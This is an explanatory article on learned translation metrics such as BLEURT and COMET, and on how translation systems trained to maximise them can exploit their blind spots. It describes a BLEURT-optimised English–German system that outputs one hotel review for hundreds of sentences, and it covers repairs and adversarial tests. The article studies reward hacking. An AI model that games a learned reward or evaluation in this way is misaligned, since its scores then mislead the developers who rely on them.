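# Absurd translations that learned metrics such as BLEURT score highly

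## Learned translation metrics and the ways systems are optimised against them

An English–German translation system was tuned to score higher on BLEURT, a program that grades translations. The tuned system produced the same garbled hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences, and BLEURT gave the review high scores even though it was not a translation of any of them.

Learned metrics such as BLEURT are neural networks trained, usually on human ratings, to score translations. Developers use them because human raters are slow and expensive. The scores agree reasonably well with human ratings on the output of ordinary systems, but this agreement can break down when developers optimise a system for the score. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to score highly on a range of metrics. They found that BLEURT and another metric,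 BARTScore, have universal translations, which are fixed texts that score highly whatever the source sentence.

### Counting matching words

The older standard is BLEU, which needs a reference translation, usually by a human. It measures what share of the short word sequences in a system's output also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score when the output is too short. spBLEU and chrF work similarly, but spBLEU matches pieces of words and chrF matches runs of characters.

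Exact matching takes little compute, but it misses a lot. Suppose the reference reads "The meeting was cancelled". The output "The meeting was confirmed" shares three of its four words with the reference, while "The meeting was called off" shares three of its five, so the translation with the wrong meaning has the higher matching rate. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, describe the unmatched words as BLEU's grey zone, because the count cannot distinguish a harmless synonym from a critical mistake. BLEU is also weak on word order, since shuffling the matching sequences can leave the score roughly unchanged.

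These faults matter most when the systems being compared are all good. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for metrics, and collects human ratings to judge both. Shu and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2019 round in which almost every automatic metric's correlation with human ratings dropped to zero or below when only the top few systems were compared, with BLEU among the worst.

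### How BLEURT produces a score

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) aimed to learn the comparison from data. They trained a function f(x, x̃) to predict the human rating y from a reference x and an output x̃, without using the source sentence.

They started from BERT, an encoder (a network that turns text into vectors of numbers) that other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. The reference and the output go into BERT together, behind a marker token that opens the pair. BERT returns a vector for every token, and the vector v at the opening marker serves as a summary of the pair. One linear layer then converts it into a predicted rating:

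ŷ = Wv + b

Sellam and colleagues fitted W, b and BERT's own parameters by minimising the mean squared difference between ŷ and the human rating.

Rated translations were scarce (the training set for the 2017 WMT test held 5,360), so BLEURT added a round of training between BERT's original pretraining and fine-tuning on human ratings. The data for this round came from 1.8 million Wikipedia segments, which were altered to make about 6.5 million sentence pairs. The alterations were made by masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. The network was trained to predict nine signals that software could compute without human ratings, including the pair's BLEU score, the probability that one sentence is a round-trip translation of the other, and a classifier's estimate of whether the first sentence entails or contradicts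 the second. It was then fine-tuned on the human ratings from WMT.

The finished metric gives each output–reference pair a single score. Sellam and colleagues tested it with Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. On translations into English from the 2017 WMT data, BLEURT averaged 0.625 and sentence-level BLEU averaged 0.324. Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT still reached 0.598. The gap between BLEURT and BLEU was smaller on the noisier 2019 data, where they scored 0.338 and 0.227.

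In a harsher test, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones. As they widened the gap between the two sets, BLEURT without the Wikipedia stage fell below BLEU, while the full version held up until the most extreme split. They therefore checked the metric outside its training range, but only on output from ordinary systems, none of which had been trained against BLEURT.

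The version in use today, BLEURT-20, is a different network. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page of the project's code repository, its encoder is RemBERT, a 32-layer multilingual model. The developers fine-tuned it on about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs are cruder than the Wikipedia ones and contain either a perfect copy of the reference or a "catastrophic" output made of randomly sampled tokens. The separate Wikipedia stage belongs to the older, English-only models.

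According to Google Research, BLEURT-20 scores run roughly from 0 for a random output to 1 for a perfect one, and occasionally fall outside that range. Scores from the older models have no such reference points. Shu and colleagues found that BLEURT-Base scores for their baseline systems' output had a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48. A BLEURT score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

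A BLEURT score partly measures fluency. Most of the human raters judged whether the output adequately expressed the meaning of the reference, but Google Research also cautions in the repository notes that in practice their ratings correlate strongly with fluency, and that the synthetic training pairs further blur the distinction between the two.

### Metrics that use the source, with or without a reference

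Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source sentence to the comparison. Their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, processes the source, the output and the reference separately, and averaging over tokens leaves one vector for each: s, h and r. The main version of COMET joins several combinations of them into one long vector,

[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. A small feed-forward network turns the result into a score. The products and differences highlight where the output departs from the source and from the reference. The source vector does not appear on its own, because Rei and colleagues found that adding it improved agreement with raters by a negligible amount, and only in 8 of 18 language pairs.

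The three COMET models were each trained on a different kind of human judgement. One learned to predict how much editing a translation needs. Another learned to predict a score based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators mark each error and its severity. The third, a ranking model, was trained on pairs of translations in which raters had scored one higher, and it learned to place the better translation closer to both the source and the reference. On English–German data from WMT 2019, the ranking model's correlation with human judgements (Kendall's tau) was 0.427, compared with 0.248 for BLEU. It also beat BLEURT on five of seven language pairs into English.

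BLEURT and COMET are reference-based metrics, so someone must already have translated the sentence. Quality estimation (QE) metrics score the output against the source alone. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes COMETKiwi, a widely used QE metric, as working much like BLEURT, except that it encodes the output alongside the source. COMETKiwi was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22, the later COMET model that served as a WMT baseline. A QE metric can score a translation of any sentence, including one a user has just typed, which makes it convenient both for evaluation and as a target for optimisation.

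Some newer metrics can work with or without a reference translation. xCOMET accepts the source, the reference or both, and marks the errors in a translation as well as scoring the whole. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest MetricX, built at Google Translate on Gemma 3, an open-weights language model. This MetricX has variants with and without a reference. MetricX predicts errors, so 0 is the best score and 25 is the worst.

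| Metric | Compares the output with | Training signal | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | none; counts matching word sequences | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| BLEURT-20 | reference | WMT human ratings plus synthetic pairs | roughly 0 to 1, higher is better |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | human ratings of whole segments | roughly 0 to 1, higher is better |
| COMETKiwi | source | the same ratings as COMET-22 | roughly 0 to 1, higher is better |
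| xCOMET | source, reference or both | human quality scores and marked errors | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| MetricX-25 | source, reference or both, by variant | human ratings of whole segments and MQM scores | 0 to 25, lower is better |

The same score difference can mean different things on different metrics. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap between two systems has to be for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. The gap was 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 2.9 for MetricX-25. Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. *XQ-MEval* (2026) reports scoring bias between languages in tests of nine metrics on translations of controlled quality, so an average over several languages can disagree with human judgement.

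### Three ways to optimise against a metric

Developers normally train translation systems without a metric, by raising the probability of each next token in human translations. To improve a system's score on a metric, they can use that metric as the reward in training, to filter the system's output, or to filter the training data.

Using the score as a reward is the most direct. In minimum risk training, the method that Yan and colleagues used, the system produces several candidate translations Y of a source sentence X, and the metric assigns each a reward R(Y). Let p̃(Y) be the system's probabilities for these candidates, rescaled to sum to one. Training minimises

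L = −Σ p̃(Y) R(Y)

which is the same as maximising the average reward. Differentiating shows what a training step does:

−∇L = Σ p̃(Y) (R(Y) − R̄) ∇log p(Y|X)

Here R̄ is the average reward over the candidates. Training raises the probability of candidates with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of those below the average, in proportion to the gap. Translation quality enters the formula only through R. If the metric overrates a strange output and the system produces it, training makes that output more likely.

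Optimising a system against BLEURT need not produce absurd translations. Shu and colleagues tested whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or just teach the system to exploit the metric with meaningless sequences. They used a related method that contrasts the best and worst of ten candidates, and applied it to translation from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% in relative terms on all four datasets, while BLEU scores fell. Human raters tended to find that the new translations conveyed the meaning better and left less out. This is decent evidence that a learned metric can be a useful reward, at least with this method and fairly short fine-tuning (one or two passes over the data).

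Developers can also use a metric to select among a system's outputs without changing its parameters. In reranking, the system generates several candidate translations and the developer's software outputs the one with the highest metric score, usually from a QE metric because no reference exists yet. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each sampled translation using the other samples in place of a reference. Both methods choose only from translations the system would have produced anyway, which puts some limit on how strange the result can be, but they still make the scores less trustworthy. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use these techniques, and that the later human ranking would replace it.

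Developers can also use a metric to select training data. They score every sentence pair in a large corpus with a QE metric, discard the low-scoring pairs and train on the rest in the normal way. They can do the same with the system's own translations, keeping the best-scoring candidate for each source sentence and training on that. This second method is hard to separate clearly from reward training, because Shu and colleagues list raising the probability of the single highest-reward candidate as the simplest form of one family of reward methods. A system trained on a filtered corpus never receives a score, but whatever the metric overrates makes up a larger share of its training examples.

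### Agreement with human raters on ordinary output

Trained metrics, which people optimise translation systems against, ranked near the top at WMT for several years, but the 2025 results are more mixed. Lavie and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings at two levels. At the system level, a metric has to identify the better of two translation systems, and at the segment level, the better of two translations of the same passage. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The middle column leaves out systems that had probably been tuned on metrics.

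| Metric | System level, all systems | System level, systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics | Segment level, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

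General-purpose language models did best at the system level, along with TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3. YiSi-1, which measures similarity between word vectors and is not trained on human ratings, did best at the segment level, followed by chrF and BERTScore, another vector-similarity metric. Within the COMET and MetricX families, MetricX-25 with a reference was closest to human judgement at the system level and tied with COMET-22 for the top segment-level score. A control that scored only the source text and ignored the translation got 0.509 at the system level, and COMETKiwi was barely above that. The comparison did not include BLEURT.

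Part of the explanation is that some of the competing translation systems had used automatic metrics in their training, for instance inside a reward model. Without those systems, COMET-22 matches BLEU but is still well behind the leading metrics. Lavie and colleagues also point to deliberately difficult source texts, longer passages, fewer passages per language and a wider spread of languages, and they say the result needs more analysis. It is still the latest result from WMT, since WMT (2026) has scheduled its next conference for 28–29 October 2026.

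*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for BLEURT. It compared 29 metrics with native speakers' ratings of translations from English into six Indian languages. The translations came from general-purpose language models and from open models built for Indian languages. DeepSeek-V3, a language model prompted to score the translations, agreed most closely with the raters. BLEURT did better than COMET and xCOMET, and learned metrics as a group were more dependable than word-matching ones when scoring individual segments.

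## The BLEURT case: one hotel review for hundreds of different sentences

The hotel review came from a study in which Yan and colleagues tested metrics by training translation systems to score well on them. They fine-tuned systems on one metric at a time and used the other metrics as a check. Earlier studies had mostly compared metrics on fixed collections of translations, which don't include text that no ordinary system produces. A system in training generates new text at every step and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it can end up producing text very different from anything in those collections.

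### One step of minimum risk training

Their method, minimum risk training (MRT), is older than BLEURT. Shen, Cheng and colleagues brought it from statistical to neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) to address two problems with ordinary training. In ordinary training the system always continues a human translation, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Ordinary training also scores one word at a time, while evaluation covers whole sentences. Under MRT the system produces complete translations and learns from their scores, so it can be trained with any metric that gives each finished translation a number.

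Each training step moves probability towards the candidates that score above the average. The method is named after the expected risk, which is the average score with its sign reversed. Yan and colleagues produced 12 candidates for each source sentence using beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps the most probable partial ones.

An invented example with three candidates shows what a single step does. Candidates A and B are ordinary translations, and C is a strange text that the metric overrates.

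| Candidate | Probability | Score | Score minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good translation | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| B, a slightly worse one | 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.012 |
| C, a strange text | 0.1 | 0.86 | +0.12 | +0.012 |

The average score is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.74. A candidate's push is its weight in the earlier update formula, which is its probability times its score minus the average. Candidate A gets no push because its score equals the average. The update pushes C up and B down, although the system gave C only one chance in ten.

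As C becomes more probable, the push on it grows. Suppose that later in training A, B and C have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The average score has risen to 0.793. A's score hasn't changed, but it is now below the average, so A gets a push of −0.018. The push on C is +0.033, almost three times what it was at the start. Training therefore lowers the probability of the weaker translation, B, first and that of the good one, A, soon after.

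The same parameters serve every source sentence. A correct translation earns its score for one source, whereas a text that scores well against any reference gets a positive push wherever it turns up among the candidates. This is presumably how one text can spread over a whole test set. It does have to turn up, though. A text that beam search never produces gets no push at all, however well it would score, so a collapse depends on the system's habits as well as on the metric. (By collapse I mean the state in which a trained system gives degenerate output that hardly depends on its input.)

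Small choices in the method affect how stable it is. Shen and colleagues raised the probabilities to a small power before rescaling them, which makes the candidates' probabilities more equal. On Chinese–English validation data, a power of 0.005 clearly improved BLEU, while a power of 0.1 lowered it dramatically. They also included the reference translation among the candidates. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) found in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* that including the reference could destabilise training, because the system learned to give almost everything a low probability while keeping the reference slightly ahead. They left the reference out and got better results from beam search than from random sampling. Yan and colleagues followed them in using beam search.

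MRT has worked well with BLEU as the reward. In Chinese–English translation, Shen and colleagues found that a network trained with MRT scored up to 7.2 BLEU points higher than the same network with ordinary training. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the MRT version in 54% of cases and the ordinary version in 22%, and the other preferred the MRT version in 53% and the ordinary version in 25%. The test was small, but it suggests that the trouble with BLEURT does not come from MRT alone.

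### The English–German collapse

Yan and colleagues studied six translation directions: English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They used Transformer-base, a standard small network with six encoder and six decoder layers. They first trained each system in the ordinary way, on 4.3 million sentence pairs for German, 1.3 million for Chinese and 2.5 million for Finnish. The English–German system reached 28.4 BLEU.

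They then fine-tuned each system under seven metric settings. Three of the metrics are not trained on human ratings: BLEU, BERTScore, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that a text-generating network assigns to a sentence. The learned metrics were BLEURT-20, a version of COMET trained on MQM scores, and UniTE, which they ran in two forms, one using only the reference and one using both the source and the reference. From each run they kept the version that scored highest on that run's metric, as a developer who watched only that metric would have done.

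The table gives the English–German results as changes from the system's scores before MRT.

| Metric used as reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +1.7% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
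| UniTE, source and reference | −39% | −15% | −2.4% | −4.3% |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% but cut the BLEU score to almost zero, so the output shared almost no word sequences with the references. Training on BLEU changed nothing, probably because Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to pick the best version of the starting system.

A fall of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative. BLEU scores cannot go below zero, but COMET scores can. Unbabel's *wmt20 comet da*, which describes a closely related COMET model, gives its scores as unbounded but typically between −1 and 1. According to Unbabel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers usually normalise the human ratings used to train COMET for differences between annotators, and the raw score has no direct interpretation. An ordinary bad translation can therefore get a negative COMET score.

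The size of this fall is less certain. Elsewhere in the study, Yan and colleagues equate a 14.5% gain in COMET with about 7 points when scores are multiplied by 100, which implies a starting score near 0.48. A 435% fall from there would give roughly 0.48 − 4.35 × 0.48 = −1.6, which is below the range that Unbabel calls typical for the related model.

The most common output begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens – Hotelpersonal weitgehend zuvorkommend", roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent – hotel staff largely obliging". It then calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that means something like "help-helpful", and a second sentence praises the location and staff again. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training corpus, which helps explain why the system could produce this one so readily.

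BLEURT also gave the review high scores against references that have nothing to do with hotels. The review scored 0.869 against "123", 0.897 against the single letter "a", and 0.834 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine, although a random output should score near 0.

These scores also explain why the overall gain was only 15%. If every output scored between 0.83 and 0.90, a 15% rise would imply a starting average between 0.73 and 0.78. Real translations seldom match the reference exactly, so their scores are low enough for the hotel review to exceed them.

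The review filled 689 of the 3,003 lines in the test set. The second most common output, which differs from the first by a capital P in the middle of "HotelPersonal", filled another 386. Together they account for 36% of the test set.

Yan and colleagues measured the repetition with entropy. If a distinct output i makes up a share q of the test set, the entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

When all 3,003 lines differ, the entropy is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits, which is exactly the value for the human references. The BLEURT-trained system's output had 6.58 bits, the same as if it had used 96 sentences equally often. The two most common lines explain only part of the drop. If the other 1,928 lines had all been different, the entropy would have been about 8.3 bits, so many of those lines must have repeated too.

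### Other directions and "Mallorca!"

The result depended heavily on the language direction. The next table shows what happened when BLEURT was the reward, and the number of MRT steps before BLEURT peaked.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
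| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | 250 |

English–Chinese collapsed too, with an even larger gain in BLEURT. English–Finnish lost half its BLEU score but only 8% of its COMET score, so it seems to have been badly damaged but not to have collapsed completely. All three directions into English stayed stable, with small gains in BLEURT and somewhat larger ones in COMET.

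The German pair is the most informative comparison because both directions used the same 4.3 million sentence pairs. The English side of that corpus contains the same hotel reviews, yet the German–English system did not start repeating them. The training corpus therefore cannot fully explain the repetition, and part of the cause must be how BLEURT scores different languages. BLEURT may still have universal translations in English, because the stable runs show only that MRT did not reach one from these starting points.

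BARTScore was a worse reward than BLEURT. Training on it caused a collapse in every direction except Finnish–English, five of the six. In German–English, where BLEURT had been harmless, the two most common outputs filled 141 and 137 lines. Both repeated "Mallorca!" and differed only in the number of repetitions. Translating into English therefore does not always prevent collapse under MRT.

A second version of BARTScore failed differently. It measures how probable the reference is given the output, while the other versions measure the probability of the output or combine the two directions. Training on this version produced universal suffixes, text that the system could add to the end of a correct translation without lowering its score. The translation stays readable until the suffix starts, so someone skimming the output could miss the suffix more easily than a page of "Mallorca!".

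COMET and UniTE caused no collapse in any translation direction, but they lowered BLEU in all of them, by up to 39% in English–German. Yan and colleagues suggest that the systems may have begun to keep the reference's meaning but change its words. That is plausible, since COMET and UniTE scores mostly rose together, but real errors could also account for part of such a large fall. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of it was harmless paraphrase.

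### Two repairs

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs, adding either word-level information or a second metric to the reward. They tested both on English–German, where using BLEURT alone as the reward had led to the hotel review.

The simpler repair mixes MRT with the ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the reference translation:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

Here λ sets the share of MRT. The second term grows whenever the system lowers the probability of the reference's words. A system that opens every output with "Lage vom Hotel" must do this, because most references begin differently. The mixed loss therefore penalizes the collapse even while BLEURT rewards it.

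As the share of ordinary loss increased, the fall in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned metrics rose. Yan and colleagues also looked at pure MRT early in training, before the collapse. By then BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had improved more than they did under the mixed loss, but BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall. Stopping early is therefore an imperfect alternative, provided that someone monitors a metric other than the one used in training.

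Edunov and colleagues had already tested the mixed loss in 2017, on German–English with BLEU as the reward. Their system scored 32.21 BLEU after ordinary training, 32.45 after MRT alone and 32.85 with the mixed loss, in which the ordinary loss had a weight of 0.3. They concluded that the best results required both losses. Pure MRT is therefore a harsher setting than the established recipe. It is good for exposing a metric's flaws, but it probably overstates the danger to a developer who uses both losses.

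The other fix keeps pure MRT but combines two metrics in the reward. Yan and colleagues paired BLEURT once with BERTScore and once with COMET. Both pairs prevented the collapse, and the entropy of the output returned to 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references. Word-level metric scores changed little with either pair. COMET and UniTE scores improved with BERTScore in the reward, and rose by about 14.5% with COMET in the reward.

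The invented example shows why a second metric can make such a difference. Suppose COMET scores candidates A and B at 0.48 and 0.44, and the strange text C at −1.6, about the level of the collapsed system. If the reward is the plain average of BLEURT and COMET, the three rewards become 0.61, 0.57 and −0.37. The expected reward is then 0.50, and the pushes are +0.066, +0.021 and −0.087. Candidate C, which had been gaining probability, now loses it faster than either of the others gains it. This works only because COMET gives C a low score where BLEURT gives it a high one. If both metrics overrated C, training on their average would still push the model toward it.

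Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET by 14.5%, compared with 13.4% for training on COMET alone, and avoided the 15% loss in BLEU. The difference in COMET is too small to support a strong conclusion. The preserved BLEU score is more interesting because BLEU was not part of the reward.

The gain in UniTE is weaker evidence of better translation than it seems. Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to rise and fall together during MRT, and COMET and UniTE are both built on XLM-RoBERTa. A system trained on COMET may score well on UniTE because it translates better, or because both metrics miss the same errors.

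### What the metrics could not check

Yan and colleagues had no human ratings of their systems' output. This hardly matters for the collapse, since anyone who reads German can see that a hotel review is not a translation of a news report. But it weakens the claim that translations improved in the repaired systems and in the directions into English, because the evidence there is moderate gains on several metrics.

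Relying on other metrics also limits which flaws the method can find. It exposes a flaw when the metric used for training rises and the others fall. If all the metrics overrate the same text, they rise together and the run looks like a success. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that training on a metric can raise the others' scores without proving that the metric is robust.

When the English–Chinese system collapsed after training with BLEURT as the reward, its BLEU score fell by 97% but its BARTScore rose by 2.4%. Someone checking only BARTScore would have seen a slight improvement. Using BLEURT to check a system trained on BARTScore would have worked better, at least for German. When BARTScore was the reward in English–German, BLEURT fell by 80%, so BLEURT does not give high scores to all degenerate text.

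The stability of COMET and UniTE warrants the same caution. MRT can only reinforce texts that beam search produces. Yan and colleagues note that beam search has biases and that other ways of generating candidates might give different results. A larger system, or one trained on a different corpus, would also produce different candidates.

### Why Shu and colleagues found better translations

Two years earlier, Shu and colleagues had trained systems on BLEURT, and human raters tended to prefer the new translations. Training on a smoothed version of BLEU raised scores much less. Their positive result deserves weight because their study includes human ratings, which the later one lacks.

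The two studies contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. Shu and colleagues translated only into English. Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT stable when translating into English, and both studies include German–English. Where the studies overlap, using BLEURT as a reward caused no collapse, and BLEU fell in both.

| | Shu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | four, all into English | three into English, three out of it |
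| Loss | contrast between the best and worst of ten candidates | expected risk over 12 candidates |
| Training on BLEURT | one or two passes over the data | from under a tenth of a pass to more than two |
| Human ratings | yes | no |
| Outcome | better meaning and coverage | stable into English, collapse into German and Chinese |

The gains in BLEURT are hard to compare. Shu and colleagues reported rises of more than 10%, while the later gains for translation into English were all below 2%. But Shu and colleagues' baseline outputs averaged only 0.18 on the older BLEURT-Base scale, so a 10% rise from that average is about 0.02.

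The loss might explain some of the difference. Shu and colleagues used what they call a contrastive-margin loss, which they describe as fast and stable. In the margin losses that Edunov and colleagues describe, the update stops once the better candidate leads the other by a set margin. Expected risk keeps moving probability towards the top-scoring candidate as long as the candidates differ in score.

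However, a margin would not keep a strange text out. In the invented example, C has the best score and B the worst, so a loss that contrasts the two would start by raising C's probability. It would also ignore how low that probability is, which under MRT at least keeps the first increase small. The margin might, though, end the process earlier.

The amount of training does not fully explain the collapses. English–German needed 5,750 steps, more than two passes over the data, but English–Chinese reached its collapsed peak after 3,500 steps, less than half of the 7,927 in one pass. Measured in passes, that run was shorter than any that Shu and colleagues used. Stopping after one or two passes is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

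The language of the output is therefore the best-supported explanation. In the later study, the metric, the loss and the network were the same for every translation direction, and only the systems translating out of English collapsed under BLEURT. The two studies also used different versions of BLEURT. The earlier one used BLEURT-Base, which belongs to the line that Sellam and colleagues began for English, and the later one used BLEURT-20, which is multilingual. This difference cannot explain the split between directions in the later study, because BLEURT-20 scored all six, but it could have contributed to the better results in the earlier study.

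The comparison supports a fairly narrow conclusion about BLEURT as a reward. For translation into English, one study with human raters found an improvement and another found no collapse. For translation into German and Chinese, pure MRT on BLEURT-20 made the systems collapse. Training an English–German system on BLEURT-20 with the contrastive loss would show whether changing the loss can prevent this collapse.

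## Why a metric gives unrelated text a high score

Training the English–German system with a different loss might have stopped it from producing the hotel review, but BLEURT would still have scored the review at 0.87 against the reference "123". Researchers have offered three explanations for such scores: repeated sentences in the training data, the scoring formula, and the geometry of the vectors that represent text inside a network. All three build on the fact that a metric learns almost entirely from the output of real translation systems.

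### What the ratings leave open

A learned metric gives a score even to text unlike any of the translations it was trained on, and that score depends on the patterns the network found in the human ratings. One of these patterns is probably that fluent translations get high ratings. Real systems seldom translate a news report as a holiday review, so nearly every fluent sentence in the rated data is also relevant. A network that mostly scored fluency would make few mistakes on that data.

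Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, showed how easily a metric picks up an irrelevant pattern. They trained a COMET model on translations labelled with the year of the WMT competition they came from. The average human rating was 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. The researchers then scored the same test set several times, changing only the year at the front of each translation. The set scored slightly higher with the label 2021 (0.749) than with the label 2019 (0.737).

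Testing a metric on deliberately bad translations shows which errors it misses. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) paired bad translations with proper ones and counted how often the metric scored the proper one higher. They trained one version on human ratings alone and another on the same ratings plus a small share of synthetic bad translations.

| Bad translation | Correct rankings, ratings only | Correct rankings, with synthetic examples |
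|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 51.4% | 94.1% |
| Random words | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 81.0% | 99.1% |
| Translation with part missing | 68.8% | 96.3% |
| Translation given twice | 87.6% | 94.4% |

When trained only on ratings, the metric did no better than chance on empty strings and failed on nearly one in five unrelated sentences, though it handled random words well. The previous year's MetricX had trained on synthetic empty strings but not on doubled translations. It ranked 100% of the empty strings correctly but only 38% of the doubled translations, so training on one kind of bad translation evidently leaves the metric vulnerable to others. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

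The result is relevant to BLEURT-20 because its synthetic "catastrophic" outputs consist of random tokens. If BLEURT resembles MetricX in this respect, those examples covered a failure it would have detected without them, but not fluent text on the wrong subject. The hotel review is mostly grammatical German, apart from "hilfehilfsbereit".

COMET has similar gaps. Under the rating guidelines, an empty translation should score 0 because it preserves none of the meaning. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 gave empty strings an average of 0.34 to 0.39, depending on the language direction. Fluent human sentences that belonged to other sources averaged 0.33 to 0.43. A real system, Online-A, scored between 0.80 and 0.86, so COMET-22 separates translations from non-translations quite well on average, but its individual scores are less reliable. Across eight directions, an empty line outscored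 Online-A's translation in 21 of 12,861 cases with COMET-22 and in 25 with COMETKiwi. The score of an empty line also varied with the source sentence, although it should be 0 for every source.

Text in the wrong language scores much higher than empty text. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Online-A's Russian translations with its Ukrainian translations of the same English sentences, the COMET-22 score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, higher than the 0.463 for unrelated sentences in correct Russian. COMET has no input that specifies the target language, and its encoder handles many languages, so a translation can resemble the reference in meaning even if it is useless to a reader of Russian.

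*ACES* (2022), a test set of translations with planted errors, also reports that metrics did poorly overall on hallucinated content, and that the baseline metrics did especially poorly.

Learned metrics also make the opposite mistake, lowering a translation's score too much for a small edit. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) looked for such edits by running search programs that swapped, inserted or deleted words or characters in German–English translations from three WMT years. They kept an edit if it lowered the score from BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less probable under a language model. Human raters then judged a sample of the original and edited translations.

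In one case the reference mentioned "just a large pot", and the edit changed "pot" to "casserole". COMET's score fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by about 1. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search method, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. This establishes that excessive penalties are easy to find, but not that they are typical, because Huang and Baldwin selected edits that had sharply lowered the metrics' scores. Agreement with the raters fell most on the 2022 translations, which were better than the earlier ones. Huang and Baldwin think this is because BLEURT and COMET had been trained on data from previous years.

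The lack of suitable examples explains why a metric can be wrong about unrelated text, but not which texts it will overrate. Most unrelated sentences score far below real translations on COMET. If the same is true of BLEURT, the hotel review must have some property that most sentences lack.

### Repeated hotel reviews

Yan and colleagues trained their English–German system on the WMT14 corpus, which contains hotel reviews that are nearly interchangeable. Every example they print includes the words "the room was clean and comfortable", and most also praise the location or the staff. They cite earlier research that traced particular hallucinations in translation systems to particular kinds of noise in the training corpus. A system trained many times on the same few sentences can easily produce them, even when the source has nothing to do with hotels.

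This explains well how hotel reviews became candidates in minimum risk training, but it doesn't explain why BLEURT scored the review above real translations.

Yan and colleagues suggest an explanation for that part but didn't test it. BLEURT is also trained on translation data, and its developers added synthetic pairs, which they say may have amplified any noise in the data. There are reasons to doubt this. Huang and Baldwin describe the German–English data from WMT as mainly news, so BLEURT's rated examples probably contain few hotel reviews. The English–Chinese system also collapsed, though it was trained on a different corpus.

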